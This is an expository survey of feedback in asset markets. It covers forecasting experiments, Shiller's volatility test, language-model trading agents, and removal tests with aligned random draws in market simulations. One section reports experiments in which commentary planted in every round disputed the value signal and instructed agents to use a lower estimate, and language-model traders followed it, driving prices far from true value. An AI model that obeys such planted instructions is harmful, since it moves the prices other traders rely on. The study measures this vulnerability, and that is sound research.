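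Under negative feedback, a higher average forecast lowered the price, as when farmers who expect high prices grow more and create a glut. Under positive feedback, it raised the price, as when investors who expect a rise buy shares. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback”*, gives the two rules:

negative: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + random term

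positive: price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast) + random term

If everyone forecasts 60, both rules give a price of 60, apart from the random term. A one-unit change in the average forecast moves the price by about 0.95 under both rules, but in opposite directions.

Prices converged quickly to the fundamental value of 60 under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they swung widely and stayed away from it for long periods. The fundamental value never changed, so those swings were not responses to news about it.

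The sizes of the forecasting errors suggest why.

| Average forecast | Price under negative feedback | Price under positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.5 | 50.5 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 70 | 50.5 | 69.5 |

If everyone forecasts 70 under negative feedback, the price differs from their forecast by 19.5, which gives them a strong reason to change their forecasts. Under positive feedback the difference is only 0.5, so participants can earn almost the maximum score for accuracy while the price is nearly 10 above fundamental value.

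The price rule alone does not make the positive-feedback market run away. If everyone forecasts that the last price will repeat, the loop gain is 0.95, and an initial gap between the price and 60 halves in about 14 periods. But people often expect recent changes to continue. If everyone expects half of the latest change to happen again, a stray rise of 1 grows to 1.43 and then 1.56 over the next two periods before it fades. Under negative feedback, the same habit would fail much more visibly, because the price would swing from one side of 60 to the other, missing it by 1.43, then 2.5, then 4.3. The negative-feedback groups converged anyway, so their participants presumably dropped such habits quickly.

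This is the cleanest available comparison of positive and negative feedback with the true value held constant. However, the negative treatment represented a commodity market and the positive one a speculative asset market, which could also have influenced the participants' forecasts if they knew this.

The two rules also show how feedback can help a price reach its value. Suppose the value rises from 60 to 80 while everyone still forecasts 60. In the positive rule, 4 replaces 3, and the price at first rises by only 0.95. Almost all of the warranted rise of 20 must come from participants reacting to one another. In the negative rule, 164 replaces 123, and the price jumps to 99 before reactions bring it back. An alarm based on the strength of positive feedback would flag the first adjustment, even though the price moves towards its value throughout.

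### Estimating value from later dividends

In a real market, an analyst has to estimate fundamental value. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, did this by calculating p* for each year, the price that someone with perfect foresight would have paid. He added up all later dividends, discounting them so that more distant payments counted for less. He removed inflation and long-run growth from the figures and assumed a constant discount rate.

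If the market is efficient, the actual price p is the best available forecast of p*. The two differ by a forecast error u:

p* = p + u

The errors of a good forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast itself. If high forecasts were usually too high, for instance, the forecaster could improve them by lowering them. The variance of p* is therefore the variance of p plus the variance of u. Since a variance cannot be negative,

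σ(p) ≤ σ(p*)

where σ is the standard deviation. For example, if an asset will turn out to be worth 80 or 120 with equal probability, the outcome has a standard deviation of 20. A forecaster who knows nothing always says 100, and one with perfect information says 80 or 120. No sensible forecast can vary more than the outcome does.

Shiller derived a similar limit for the change in price from one year to the next:

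σ(change in p) ≤ σ(d) / √(2r)

where d is the dividend and r is the discount rate, both after removing long-run growth. Prices broke both limits by a wide margin.

| | Standard & Poor's index, 1871–1979 | Dow Jones shares, 1928–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the price | 50.1 | 355.9 |
| Limit, from later dividends | 9.0 | 26.8 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly change | 25.2 | 239.5 |
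| Limit, from the variability of dividends | 4.8 | 32.6 |

Even the Great Depression had little effect on p*, the present value of the dividends actually paid in later years. Dividends in the Standard & Poor's data fell substantially below their growth path in only four years of the 1930s, by 10 to 25 percent. Shiller concluded that later dividends could not justify the fall in prices between 1929 and 1932. Anghel and Caraiani repeated the test for 1963–2018 in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* and found that the excess volatility had diminished but was still strong.

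### When the model of value may be wrong

Palan (2010), in *Bubbles and Crashes in Experimental Asset Markets*, explains that any test on real market data also tests the test's own assumptions, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. If a price fails Shiller's test, either the price or his model of value may be wrong.

The discount rate is the weakest part of the model. It reflects the return investors require, which nobody can observe directly. A share that will pay 5 a year forever is worth 100 if investors require 5 percent and 90 if they require 5.56 percent. A fall from 100 to 90 could therefore be a correct response to a small rise in the required return, even with no news about the company's dividends.

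Shiller acknowledged that if discount rates may vary without restriction, nobody can test the model, because any set of prices will fit some series of rates. He calculated how much the rates would have to vary to explain the prices. For the Standard & Poor's data, the usual range would have to run from about −4 to 13.5 percent, which he considered implausibly wide. But the result is sensitive to the assumption of a constant discount rate. When he replaced the constant rate for the Dow Jones shares with a short-term market interest rate, adjusted to the same average, the standard deviation of p* rose from 26.8 to about 250. He had deliberately chosen a rate that moved more than he thought a real discount rate would.

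Palan reports that Marsh and Merton (1986) reversed Shiller's result by changing its assumptions about dividends. The price movements may also have reflected investors' fears of disasters that never happened. Shiller doubted this because a century of data contained nothing that could justify the movements, but conceded that he could not rule it out.

The test gives good reason to doubt that dividend news alone drives share prices. It cannot identify which price changes were unwarranted, and it does not show that feedback caused them. An operator could not use it to judge a ten-minute fall.

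Even with a perfect model, testers would have to choose whether to judge a response by the truth or by what people could reasonably believe at the time. The economist Peter Garber, whom Dufwenberg and colleagues quote, counts a price change as fundamental if it follows from investors' beliefs about future returns, even if a fraud created those beliefs. By that standard, the price rise after the false tariff headline of April 2025 could be warranted for as long as traders had good reason to believe the headline, although it was a mistake from the start if judged by the true value. A specification has to define which standard applies so that testers label the same event the same way.

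### Reversal as a substitute for value

Over a few minutes, the choice of value model matters less. Long-run dividends and required returns rarely change and then change back within ten minutes, so a price that falls and promptly recovers was probably too low at the bottom. An analyst can measure the reversed share of a fall as

reversed share = (later price − lowest price) / (starting price − lowest price)

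Suppose that the price later returns to its fundamental value after each of the three falls from 100 to 90 described earlier. The reversed share is 0 when news caused the whole fall, 1 when reactions did, and 0.6 in the mixed case. In each case it equals the unwarranted share, and the analyst can calculate it without estimating fundamental value.

The reversal test depends on the price returning to its fundamental value soon, but errors can last much longer than a flash crash. The markets with positive feedback between forecasts and prices stayed away from the fundamental value of 60 for long periods, so a test with a short deadline would have classified many of those wrong prices as warranted. In Shiller's Standard & Poor's data, a price 10 points above its growth path tended to fall back by about 1.5 points over the next year. At that pace, about half of the gap remains after four years.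 The price level explained only 9 percent of the variation in the following year's changes, so this tendency to fall back is hard to detect in a short record.

A price that analysts judge too high can also keep rising. Palan describes a study by Guenster and colleagues, who estimated values for American industries and identified a bubble when an industry's price grew faster than its estimated value and suddenly accelerated. After such a signal, abnormal returns averaged 0.41 to 0.64 percent, but the probability of a crash in the following months doubled. In a model by De Long and colleagues, informed speculators contribute to such rises by buying first and then selling to trend followers, who push the price up further. Price movements in this model continue in the short run and reverse in the long run. Several studies have found a similar pattern in real markets, with reversals over periods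 of 13 to 60 months, but later work suggests that the pattern may be weakening or disputes that it exists.

Waiting longer allows more time for a mistaken price to be corrected, but also more time for unrelated news to move it. Suppose a share's hourly price changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 144 trading hours, about a month, the standard deviation of the total change is 6, as large as the reversal in the mixed case.

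A reversal can also be a correct response to new information. If a court rules against a company and another court suspends the ruling an hour later, the company's stock price may fall from 100 to 90 and return to 100. Both changes are warranted, even though the reversed share is 1. The analyst has to check whether the news changed before counting the recovery as evidence of an earlier mistake.

A temporary change does not have to involve feedback either. When one fund sells heavily, the price can fall and then recover as new offers to buy arrive, even if no other agent reacted to the fall. Palan cites a study by Schlag and Stoll that separated temporary from lasting effects in 1998 trading linked to the DAX, a German share index. The effect of options trading on the index was largely temporary, which suggests that it came from a shortage of willing counterparties. Futures traders, by contrast,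 appeared to have information that quoted prices did not yet reflect.

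## Language-model traders in markets with a known value

Researchers have begun to run laboratory markets with language models in place of people. They set the asset's value, as in the human experiments, and can also give every trader the same true or false information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues used such a market to find out when similar trading by many agents moves the price towards the asset's value and when it moves the price away from it.

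### Corrective and residual trading

Ross and colleagues split each agent's order into a corrective part, which is proportional to the gap between value and price, and a residual:

a = λ(F − P) + r

- a is the agent's order in shares, positive for buying and negative for selling.
- F is the fundamental value and P is the current price.
- λ is the agent's gap sensitivity, the number of extra shares it buys on average for each extra dollar of gap.
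- r is the residual, the part of the order that the gap does not explain.

They estimate λ by regression, dividing the covariance of the orders and the gap by the variance of the gap. This makes the residual uncorrelated with the gap. If the value is 120, the price is 100 and λ is 1.2, the corrective part is a purchase of 24 shares. An agent that buys 30 has a residual of 6, and one that buys 10 has a residual of −14. A residual is not necessarily a mistake, since it can reflect a recent price trend, a shortage of cash or something the agent read.

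In their market, the price changes each round by the average order times a constant, δ. Without residuals, a fraction 1 − δλ of the gap between price and value remains after each round. With δλ = 0.3, a gap of 20 shrinks to 14 and then to 9.8. This negative feedback brings the price to its value. But if the agents trade too aggressively, the same rule can drive the price further from its value each round. With δλ = 2.5, a gap of 20 becomes −30 and then 45, even though every agent knows the correct value.

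### Why correlated residuals do not average out

Independent residuals largely cancel in a large crowd, but correlated ones do not. Suppose N residuals each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

Var(average residual) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

As more agents join, (1 − ρ)σ² / N shrinks towards zero, while ρσ² stays the same and sets a floor.

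Ross and colleagues measured the floor by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the residuals of all 21 pairs of models. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. Averaging any number of such models would therefore reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

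Pairs of models with higher average scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had more strongly correlated residuals. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Average score and shared company together explained 58 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs. The 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them, so this evidence is weaker than their number suggests. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, and that random variation would lower their correlations.

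The models answered separately, without access to one another's orders, so feedback caused none of this correlation. They all received the same scenarios, and two models that respond sensibly to the same analyst's view will have correlated residuals.

An appendix to the paper divides the residual into a component shared within a model family, one shared by all agents, and one specific to each agent. If these make up 30, 20 and 50 percent of the variance, the correlation between two agents is 0.5 if they are from the same family and 0.2 if they are not. Using several model families reduces the correlation but does not remove it. In the simulated market, the largest component shared by all agents came from their identical starting portfolios, which made the agents run out of cash or shares at about the same time.

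### Correlated trading with a trusted and a disputed signal

Each market ran for 100 rounds and contained copies of one language model and noise traders, which buy and sell at random. The true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. The language-model traders saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy signal of the true value. Ross and colleagues measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

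When the traders had no reason to doubt the signal, tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. At full participation, models with higher gap sensitivity had lower errors, as the price rule predicts for moderate values of δλ.

In another set of runs, every trader also read eight pieces of commentary each round, all containing the claim that the value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high and an instruction to use the lower estimate. Tracking error now rose with the share of language models, reaching five to seven times the error of noise traders alone. When the commentary was neutral instead, every order moved the price towards the true value.

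| Model | Gap sensitivity, λ | Tracking error with a trusted signal | Orders towards the true value with a disputed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (2.0 Flash with the disputed signal) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |

Agents traded quickly and in the same direction in both conditions. After the value rose to 120, such trading was justified when the signal was trusted, because the price needed to rise by 20. When the signal was disputed, it kept the price wrong. Volatility also rose with the share of language-model traders, under both neutral and disputing commentary. An alarm based on correlation or volatility could therefore have flagged the helpful trading too.

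### Shared false signals as a rival explanation

The disputing commentary was the only planned difference from the neutral runs, so it caused the harm. An agent that believes the value is 27.5 percent lower than the signal shows orders

λ(0.725F − P) = λ(F − P) − 0.275λF

Every agent that believes the commentary has the same extra selling term, −0.275λF, whatever the others do. If the true value is 100, the price settles at 72.5. This can happen without any agent reacting to another's sales, so correlated selling at a wrong price is not evidence of feedback.

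Reactions to the price may still have added to the harm. If noise traders alone left the price near 100 throughout, their tracking error would be about 10, so the agents' error, at five to seven times that, would be 50 to 70. Prices that followed the false estimate exactly would have an error of only about 28. This rough calculation suggests that the agents sold well below even the lower estimate, which a shared false belief alone does not explain.

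An operator could separate the two explanations by replaying each agent's inputs to it in isolation, with the price history frozen at its level before the event. If the agents sell only when they see the falling price, their reactions to one another are the more likely cause. If they still sell with the price frozen, they are responding to something else, such as a shared headline. The operator must then check that shared input against an independent source, because the replay would give the same result whether the headline was true or false.

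The residual correlation can also fail to reflect the size of a shared bias. Ross and colleagues included a constant in their panel regressions, which would absorb a bias that never changes. Agents that always sell ten shares too many could therefore have uncorrelated residuals.

The market results come from five runs per setting with the trusted signal and three with the commentary. Because δ is fixed, offers to buy cannot disappear as they can on an exchange. Traders also received a value signal every round, so they did not need to learn the value from one another's orders, and the experiment provides little evidence about feedback that spreads correct information. The commentary told agents what to do as well as what to believe, so the runs that used it partly measure obedience to instructions.

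### Forecasting markets

Feedback is easier to see in forecasting experiments, because the value stays fixed and participants influence one another only through the price. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat Heemeijer and colleagues' experiment, with the same price rules and a value of 60.

| Forecasters | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
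|---|---|---|
| Humans | Converged within about 10 periods | Wide swings, sometimes settling |
| GPT-3.5 | Converged after about 25 periods | Wide, slower swings without convergence |
| GPT-4 | Converged after 10 to 15 periods | Settled quickly, slightly above 60 |

On average, human participants under positive feedback expected 67 percent of the latest price change to repeat, more than the 50 percent in the earlier example. GPT-4's figure was similar. Under negative feedback, neither people nor models followed trends systematically. The models had information about which kind of market they were in, and their strategies varied less than people's.

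GPT-4 converged in both markets when it was set to see its last three answers, but in neither when it could see only one. In one GPT-3.5 market, a long price rise stopped when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected prices to rise further. Investigators therefore cannot rely on an agent's written reasons to explain why a price turned.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models in a positive-feedback market based on a 2008 experiment with people. For 50 periods, six participants forecast the price of an asset worth 60. A market counted as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

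| Forecasters | Markets | Markets with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | – | – |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Three of the more advanced models, including Gemini 3 Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The other seven made biased forecasts without forming a full bubble.

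Results were less predictable when Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs. The mixed runs differed only in their random seeds, so no news or change in value could have caused the bubbles. In 12 percent of these runs, a bubble followed a relatively calm first half, so a calm start did not rule out a later bubble.

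Testing a model only with copies of itself can hide its effect on other agents. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini 3 Flash stopped forecasting 60 and started following the trend. It earned more than the other agents, and bubbles rose and burst faster than in markets with six Qwen3-14B agents. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and bubbles in its market took longer to form.

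Some recent models recognised the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which nobody had given it. Its stability when trading with copies of itself may therefore partly reflect knowledge of a published design, although no model reproduced the human results exactly.

### Trading markets

Results also vary widely when language models place orders instead of making forecasts. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded an asset with a constant value of 14, and compared them with 19 human markets. The average human price had a root-mean-square error of about 21, compared with 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-3.5. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models generally price assets more rationally than people.

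*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a similar market with 14 models and found exceptions. The typical error was 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing one version with another could therefore change the market's behaviour greatly, and a detector calibrated on the old version might no longer work.

Ouyang and Sui also traced how feedback enlarged the errors. When agents saw the price rise, they forecast further rises and placed more buy orders. The price tended to rise in the period after buying interest exceeded selling interest. This pattern is only a correlation, but changing the prompts gave stronger evidence that the agents' reactions drove the bubbles. Bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged these reactions and larger when prompts encouraged them.

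*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. Language-model markets converged less well to the competitive price than human markets did, and none converged completely.

### The same sale with and without reacting agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena compare the effect of a large sale with the effect of agents reacting to it. They define a flash crash as a price at least 5 percent below their simulated share's constant value of $100 within the hour. A fall in price that matches a fall in value is therefore not a crash, however fast it is.

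Value traders in this market buy 80 shares per second for each dollar that the price is below value. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, so the price should settle about $2.50 below value, where value traders buy at the same rate. The simulated fall was 2.6 percent. A faster program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes caused a fall of 9.2 percent, also close to the calculated figure. Selling pressure alone therefore caused a fall that met the definition of a flash crash.

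Wang and Saxena then added 400 agents with 300 shares each. The agents bought and sold with probabilities measured from three language models' answers to test scenarios. The table gives the price's largest fall below value, averaged over runs with the same random noise, so differences between the columns show the agents' effect.

| Sale | No agents | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
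|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The Luna agents did not trade on price changes alone and added nothing to either fall. The DeepSeek agents sold during large falls once their holdings had lost money, which added 4.1 points to the smaller fall and 8.1 points to the larger one. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the larger sale lowered the price by 35.9 percent.

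These figures depend on only nine answers per model and scenario. When Wang and Saxena resampled the DeepSeek answers, the average fall after the larger sale stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent in most resamples. Results for the smaller sale varied more, and 300 DeepSeek agents turned it into a flash crash in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the resample.

Another test used true bad news that lowered the value by 8 percent, to $92. With 400 agents, the price fell to between 9.6 and 11.1 percent below the new value, or about $82 to $83, so about half of the total fall was warranted. Feedback does not explain all of the excess, because agents tended to sell their whole holding on bad news. Luna agents ignored price changes when there was no news, so any overshoot in their runs must have come mainly from each agent overreacting to the same true report.

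## Removing agents from a simulation to find what amplified a change

Wang and Saxena ran a removal test when they compared the same sale with and without reacting agents. Nobody can run such a test in a real market. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) note in *ABIDES* that a trader cannot both buy and not buy a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. on a particular day, so a field study has nothing to compare the result with. They built the ABIDES market simulator partly to allow such comparisons.

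### The procedure

To find how much agent A added to a fall in price, the tester takes these steps:

1. Fix the shock, the starting state and all the random draws.
2. Run the simulation with A and record the fall.
3. Run it again without A, changing nothing else.
4. Subtract the second fall from the first.
5. Repeat with many random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws), and report the average difference with its standard error.

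The two runs for each seed are paired runs. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs, and the variance of a difference is

Var(fall with A) + Var(fall without A) − 2 Cov(fall with A, fall without A)

Sharing the random draws makes the covariance positive, because a seed that produces many random sellers deepens the fall in both runs. Suppose the fall has a standard deviation of 2, with or without A. The difference between two unrelated runs then has a variance of 8. If sharing the draws produces a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.8, and the tester needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.09.

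The average can make a rare but large effect look harmless. If A adds 6 to the fall in one run out of ten and nothing in the others, the average is 0.6. The tester should therefore also report how the differences vary between seeds.

### Keeping the random draws aligned

Reusing a seed does not guarantee that each decision gets the same random number in both runs. Many simulators take all their random numbers from a single sequence. Suppose the sequence begins 0.31, 0.82, 0.47. Agent A uses the first number to decide whether to trade and the second to set its order size. Agent B, which sells if its number is below 0.4, gets 0.47 and does nothing. In the run without A, B gets 0.31 and sells. The tester would count that sale as an effect of removing A, although B never observed anything A did.

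*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example from epidemic modelling. Even a vaccine that does nothing can require one extra random number per recipient, which changes the later draws for who meets whom and how long infections last. Averages over many independent seeds are still correct, but pairing runs by seed no longer reliably reduces the noise, and the difference within any one pair means little.

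Misaligned random draws can even suggest an effect in the wrong direction. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues simulated a circumcision programme that protects men against HIV in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). With a single random sequence, a significant number of paired runs showed more infections when the programme continued than when it stopped, but very few did with aligned draws.

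ABIDES avoids most of this problem by giving each agent its own random number generator. If a changed agent uses more or fewer numbers, the other agents' sequences stay the same. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests a similar separation between a learning agent and its environment, because neural networks of different sizes use different quantities of random numbers before the first step.

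If the simulator assigns random number generators to agents in order, deleting the fifth agent gives its generator to the sixth and changes every later agent's random draws. The tester can prevent this by tying each generator to an agent's name or by leaving an inactive placeholder in the deleted agent's position.

Even if each agent has its own random number generator, A's selling can lead B to place one extra order, which shifts all of B's later draws by one. Buffalo and colleagues therefore recommend computing each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "agent B, 10:03:15, order size", so that the draw doesn't depend on how many came before it.

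The modeller has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. In an example by Buffalo and colleagues, a patient sees one healthcare worker in the first run and a different one in the second. The modeller can tie the random draw for infection to the appointment or to the pair of people, and the comparison measures something different in each case. In a market, the modeller could tie a draw to B's third order of the day or to B's decision at 10:03:15.

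A simple check is to add a placebo agent that draws random numbers but never acts. If the results change, the draws are misaligned. Identical results are reassuring but do not prove that the draws will stay aligned when a real agent changes.

Aligning the draws helps less as the two runs diverge. In the HIV simulation, aligned draws reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 24 when Klein and colleagues measured infections averted after five years. The factor was 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50, because the programme had affected most of the simulated people by then. Pairing is therefore likely to help most when the tester removes one small agent and measures the result within minutes, and least when the tester removes a whole class of traders.

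### What to put in the agent's place

Deleting an agent removes everything it did, including things unrelated to feedback. For example, a market maker may amplify a price fall by withdrawing its offers to buy, but until then those offers absorb other traders' sales. Deleting the market maker removes both effects.

A neutral substitute keeps the agent's ordinary activity and drops its reactions. For example, the tester can record market maker M's offers in a run without the shock and post the same offers in the run with the shock. Suppose the price falls by 10 with M, by 14 without it, and by 8 with the substitute. M's presence made the fall 4 smaller, which an exchange needs to know if it is considering a ban on M. But M also made the fall 2 larger by withdrawing its offers instead of keeping them steady, and the exchange needs that figure to evaluate a rule against withdrawing offers.

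The tester can also keep the agent in the simulation but hide the other agents' reactions from it, by showing it prices from a run in which they did not react. This is similar to the replay with frozen prices described earlier.

| Intervention | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | All of the agent's activity | Lost liquidity can look like damping or hide amplification |
| Neutral substitute | The agent's reactions to the event | The result depends on the tester's idea of ordinary activity |
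| Cutting the view of others | Only the agent's reactions to others | The agent sees prices that conflict with those it actually trades at |

Hiding the change from agents comes closest to measuring amplification, but it also stops useful reactions. For example, a trader who buys whenever an asset's price drops below its value will no longer see the drop.

Market replay removes the reactions of every recorded participant. The tester feeds a real day's orders into a simulated exchange and adds one new order, but the recorded orders still arrive much as they did on the day. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares this method with an interactive simulation in which hundreds of simple agents can respond to the new order. In principle, the difference in price impact between the two would measure the agents' reactions, but in the paper's experiments it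 would not isolate them, because the replay used real time and the interactive market used abstract time steps with different agents.

### Subtracting an agent's ordinary influence

An agent can move the price without amplifying anything. Suppose agent A sells part of its holding every afternoon, which lowers the price by 2 even on a quiet day. A also sells when the price falls. To separate the two effects, the tester needs four runs for each seed.

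| | Fall with A | Fall without A |
|---|---|---|
| With the shock | 11 | 6 |
| Without the shock | 2 | 0 |

Comparing only the runs with the shock would give A an effect of 5. Subtracting A's effect on a quiet day gives

amplification by A = (11 − 6) − (2 − 0) = 3

Even this 3 may not all come from A's reactions. There are fewer offers to buy after a shock, so A's routine sales may lower the price by more than 2. Replacing A with a substitute that repeats A's quiet-day orders during the shock would show how much those routine sales lower the price.

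The subtraction fails when feedback can start without a shock, because the runs without a shock then contain the cascade too. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, studied such crises in a simulated market with no news or outside orders. Some traders follow the recent direction of the price, and 30 holders have bought shares with borrowed money. A holder with shares worth 800 and a debt of 700 has a stake of 100, or 12.5 percent of the shares' value. If the required minimum is 10 percent, the holder must start selling after the price falls by only 2.8 percent.

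Novotny measured how often one side of the order book was empty, then subtracted the same measure taken from matching runs in which the holders had no leverage and never traded. Trend followers can empty the book by themselves, so the subtraction keeps their effect out of the estimate for leverage. The result depended on how closely the standing offers followed the share's fundamental value.

| Weight of fundamental value in placing offers | Time with one side empty that leverage added |
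|---|---|
| 20% | 7 percentage points |
| 15% | 25 percentage points |
| 10% | 35 percentage points |
| 0% | 44 percentage points |

When all the offers followed fundamental value, the same leverage caused no forced sales. A tester who removed the leverage from that market would find no effect and might conclude that it was harmless. The result of a removal test therefore applies only to the conditions tested, so the tester should vary those conditions as well as the random seeds.

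### When either of two agents would have been enough

Suppose true news justifies a fall in price from 100 to 96. Programs A and B each respond to such a fall by selling until the price reaches 90.

| Agents present | Fall |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 10 |
| Both | 10 |

If the tester removes A, B does all the selling and the fall is still 10. Removing B makes no difference either. Removing one agent at a time therefore gives each an effect of 0, even though removing both would make the fall 6 smaller. This is overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

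The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, avoids this result. The tester starts with neither agent, adds A and B one at a time in each order, and records how much each one increases the fall. Whichever agent comes first increases it by 6, and the other by 0, so averaging over both orders gives each agent 3.

With n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

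value of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [fall with S and i − fall with S]

The sum covers every set S of other agents, including the empty set, and s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i. In the example, the fraction is one half for both sets, so A's value is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. The agents' values add up to the fall with all of them present minus the fall with none present, which is 6 here. An agent that dampens the fall, such as a reliable market maker, can have a negative value.

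Dividing the total effect among the agents can hide how they interacted. Suppose instead that A and B add to the fall only when both are present, so the price falls by 4 with either one alone and by 10 with both. Removing either agent now reduces the fall by 6. These two effects add up to twice the true total, but the Shapley values are again 3 and 3. An operator could prevent the extra fall in this case by changing either agent, but would have to change both in the first case. The tester should therefore report the fall for each combination of agents along with the Shapley values.

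The number of combinations doubles with every agent. Twenty agents have about a million combinations, so running 100 seeds for each would take more than 100 million runs, and 100 agents have about 10³⁰ combinations. The tester can instead sample random orders in which to remove the agents. With 100 agents, each order takes 101 runs, so 1,000 orders take 101,000. If an agent's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate of its Shapley value from 1,000 orders has a standard error of about 0.06.

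Testers can also treat all agents of one type as a single unit. Five types have only 32 combinations, but some of these make no sense as markets. A simulation without any buyers will produce an enormous fall in price, which the Shapley value will include in its average. Testers can better avoid this by replacing each type with a neutral substitute instead of deleting it.

### Causing a change and making it unwarranted

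A removal test can show that an agent caused a change, but not that the change was a mistake. Suppose the informed seller in the earlier example single-handedly brings the price from 100 to its new value of 90. The test correctly attributes the whole fall to her, even though the fall was warranted.

The tester can apply the same subtraction to the distance between the price and the fundamental value. The final distance is 0 with the informed trader and 10 without her, so she reduced the distance by 10.

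The same price change can increase the error in one case and remove it in another. Suppose the price falls to 96 without agents A and B and to 90 with them.

| Agents present | Price | Distance if the value is 96 | Distance if the value is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 96 | 0 | 6 |
| A and B | 90 | 6 | 0 |

If the value is 96, A and B pushed the price below it. If the value is 90, they completed the adjustment, which agents can do when they infer bad news from an informed trader's sales. The amplification is 6 in both cases. Without M's offers, the price would have fallen by 14. That damping would have been harmful if the value had fallen to 86.

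### Simulated crashes with planted sellers

Most crash simulations add an agent instead of removing one. In *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012) simulated the E-mini futures market with several classes of traders. The traders do not plan or forecast, and the classes differ in how quickly they place orders and where in the order book.

Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, used that model to test the effect of a large seller like the one in the 2010 Flash Crash. That seller's part in the real event is disputed. The simulated seller's orders are limited to a fixed percentage of the previous minute's trading volume. They ran 77 combinations of order size and waiting time between orders, 100 times each, and counted a price fall of more than 5 percent within five minutes as a flash crash.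 Crashes became more likely as orders grew larger or more frequent. For each waiting time, crashes were very rare below some critical order size.

The seller could create feedback on its own, because its sales add to the trading volume that limits its next order. If each order is 9 percent of the last minute's volume and the seller places one every ten seconds, its six orders make up 54 percent of the volume. This loop gain of 0.54 is enough to raise total volume to about 2.2 times what the others trade. At one order every five seconds, the gain is 1.08 and volume keeps growing until something stops it. This rough calculation ignores the other traders' responses, but a tester could measure the loop directly by substituting a seller that places orders of the same average size on a fixed schedule.

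Paulin and colleagues also point out that two such sellers are exactly equivalent to one that trades twice as often. Two sellers could therefore cross the critical level together when neither would alone. In that case, removing either one would prevent the crash.

*High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) adds a similar seller to its own E-mini simulation. The crash was smaller when traders who act on fundamental value traded more often. Its size did not rise or fall steadily as the seller's share of volume increased, or as market makers accepted larger holdings. A removal test could miss such a pattern because it compares only an agent's full activity with none. An exchange setting a limit on the seller's share would have to simulate intermediate levels too.

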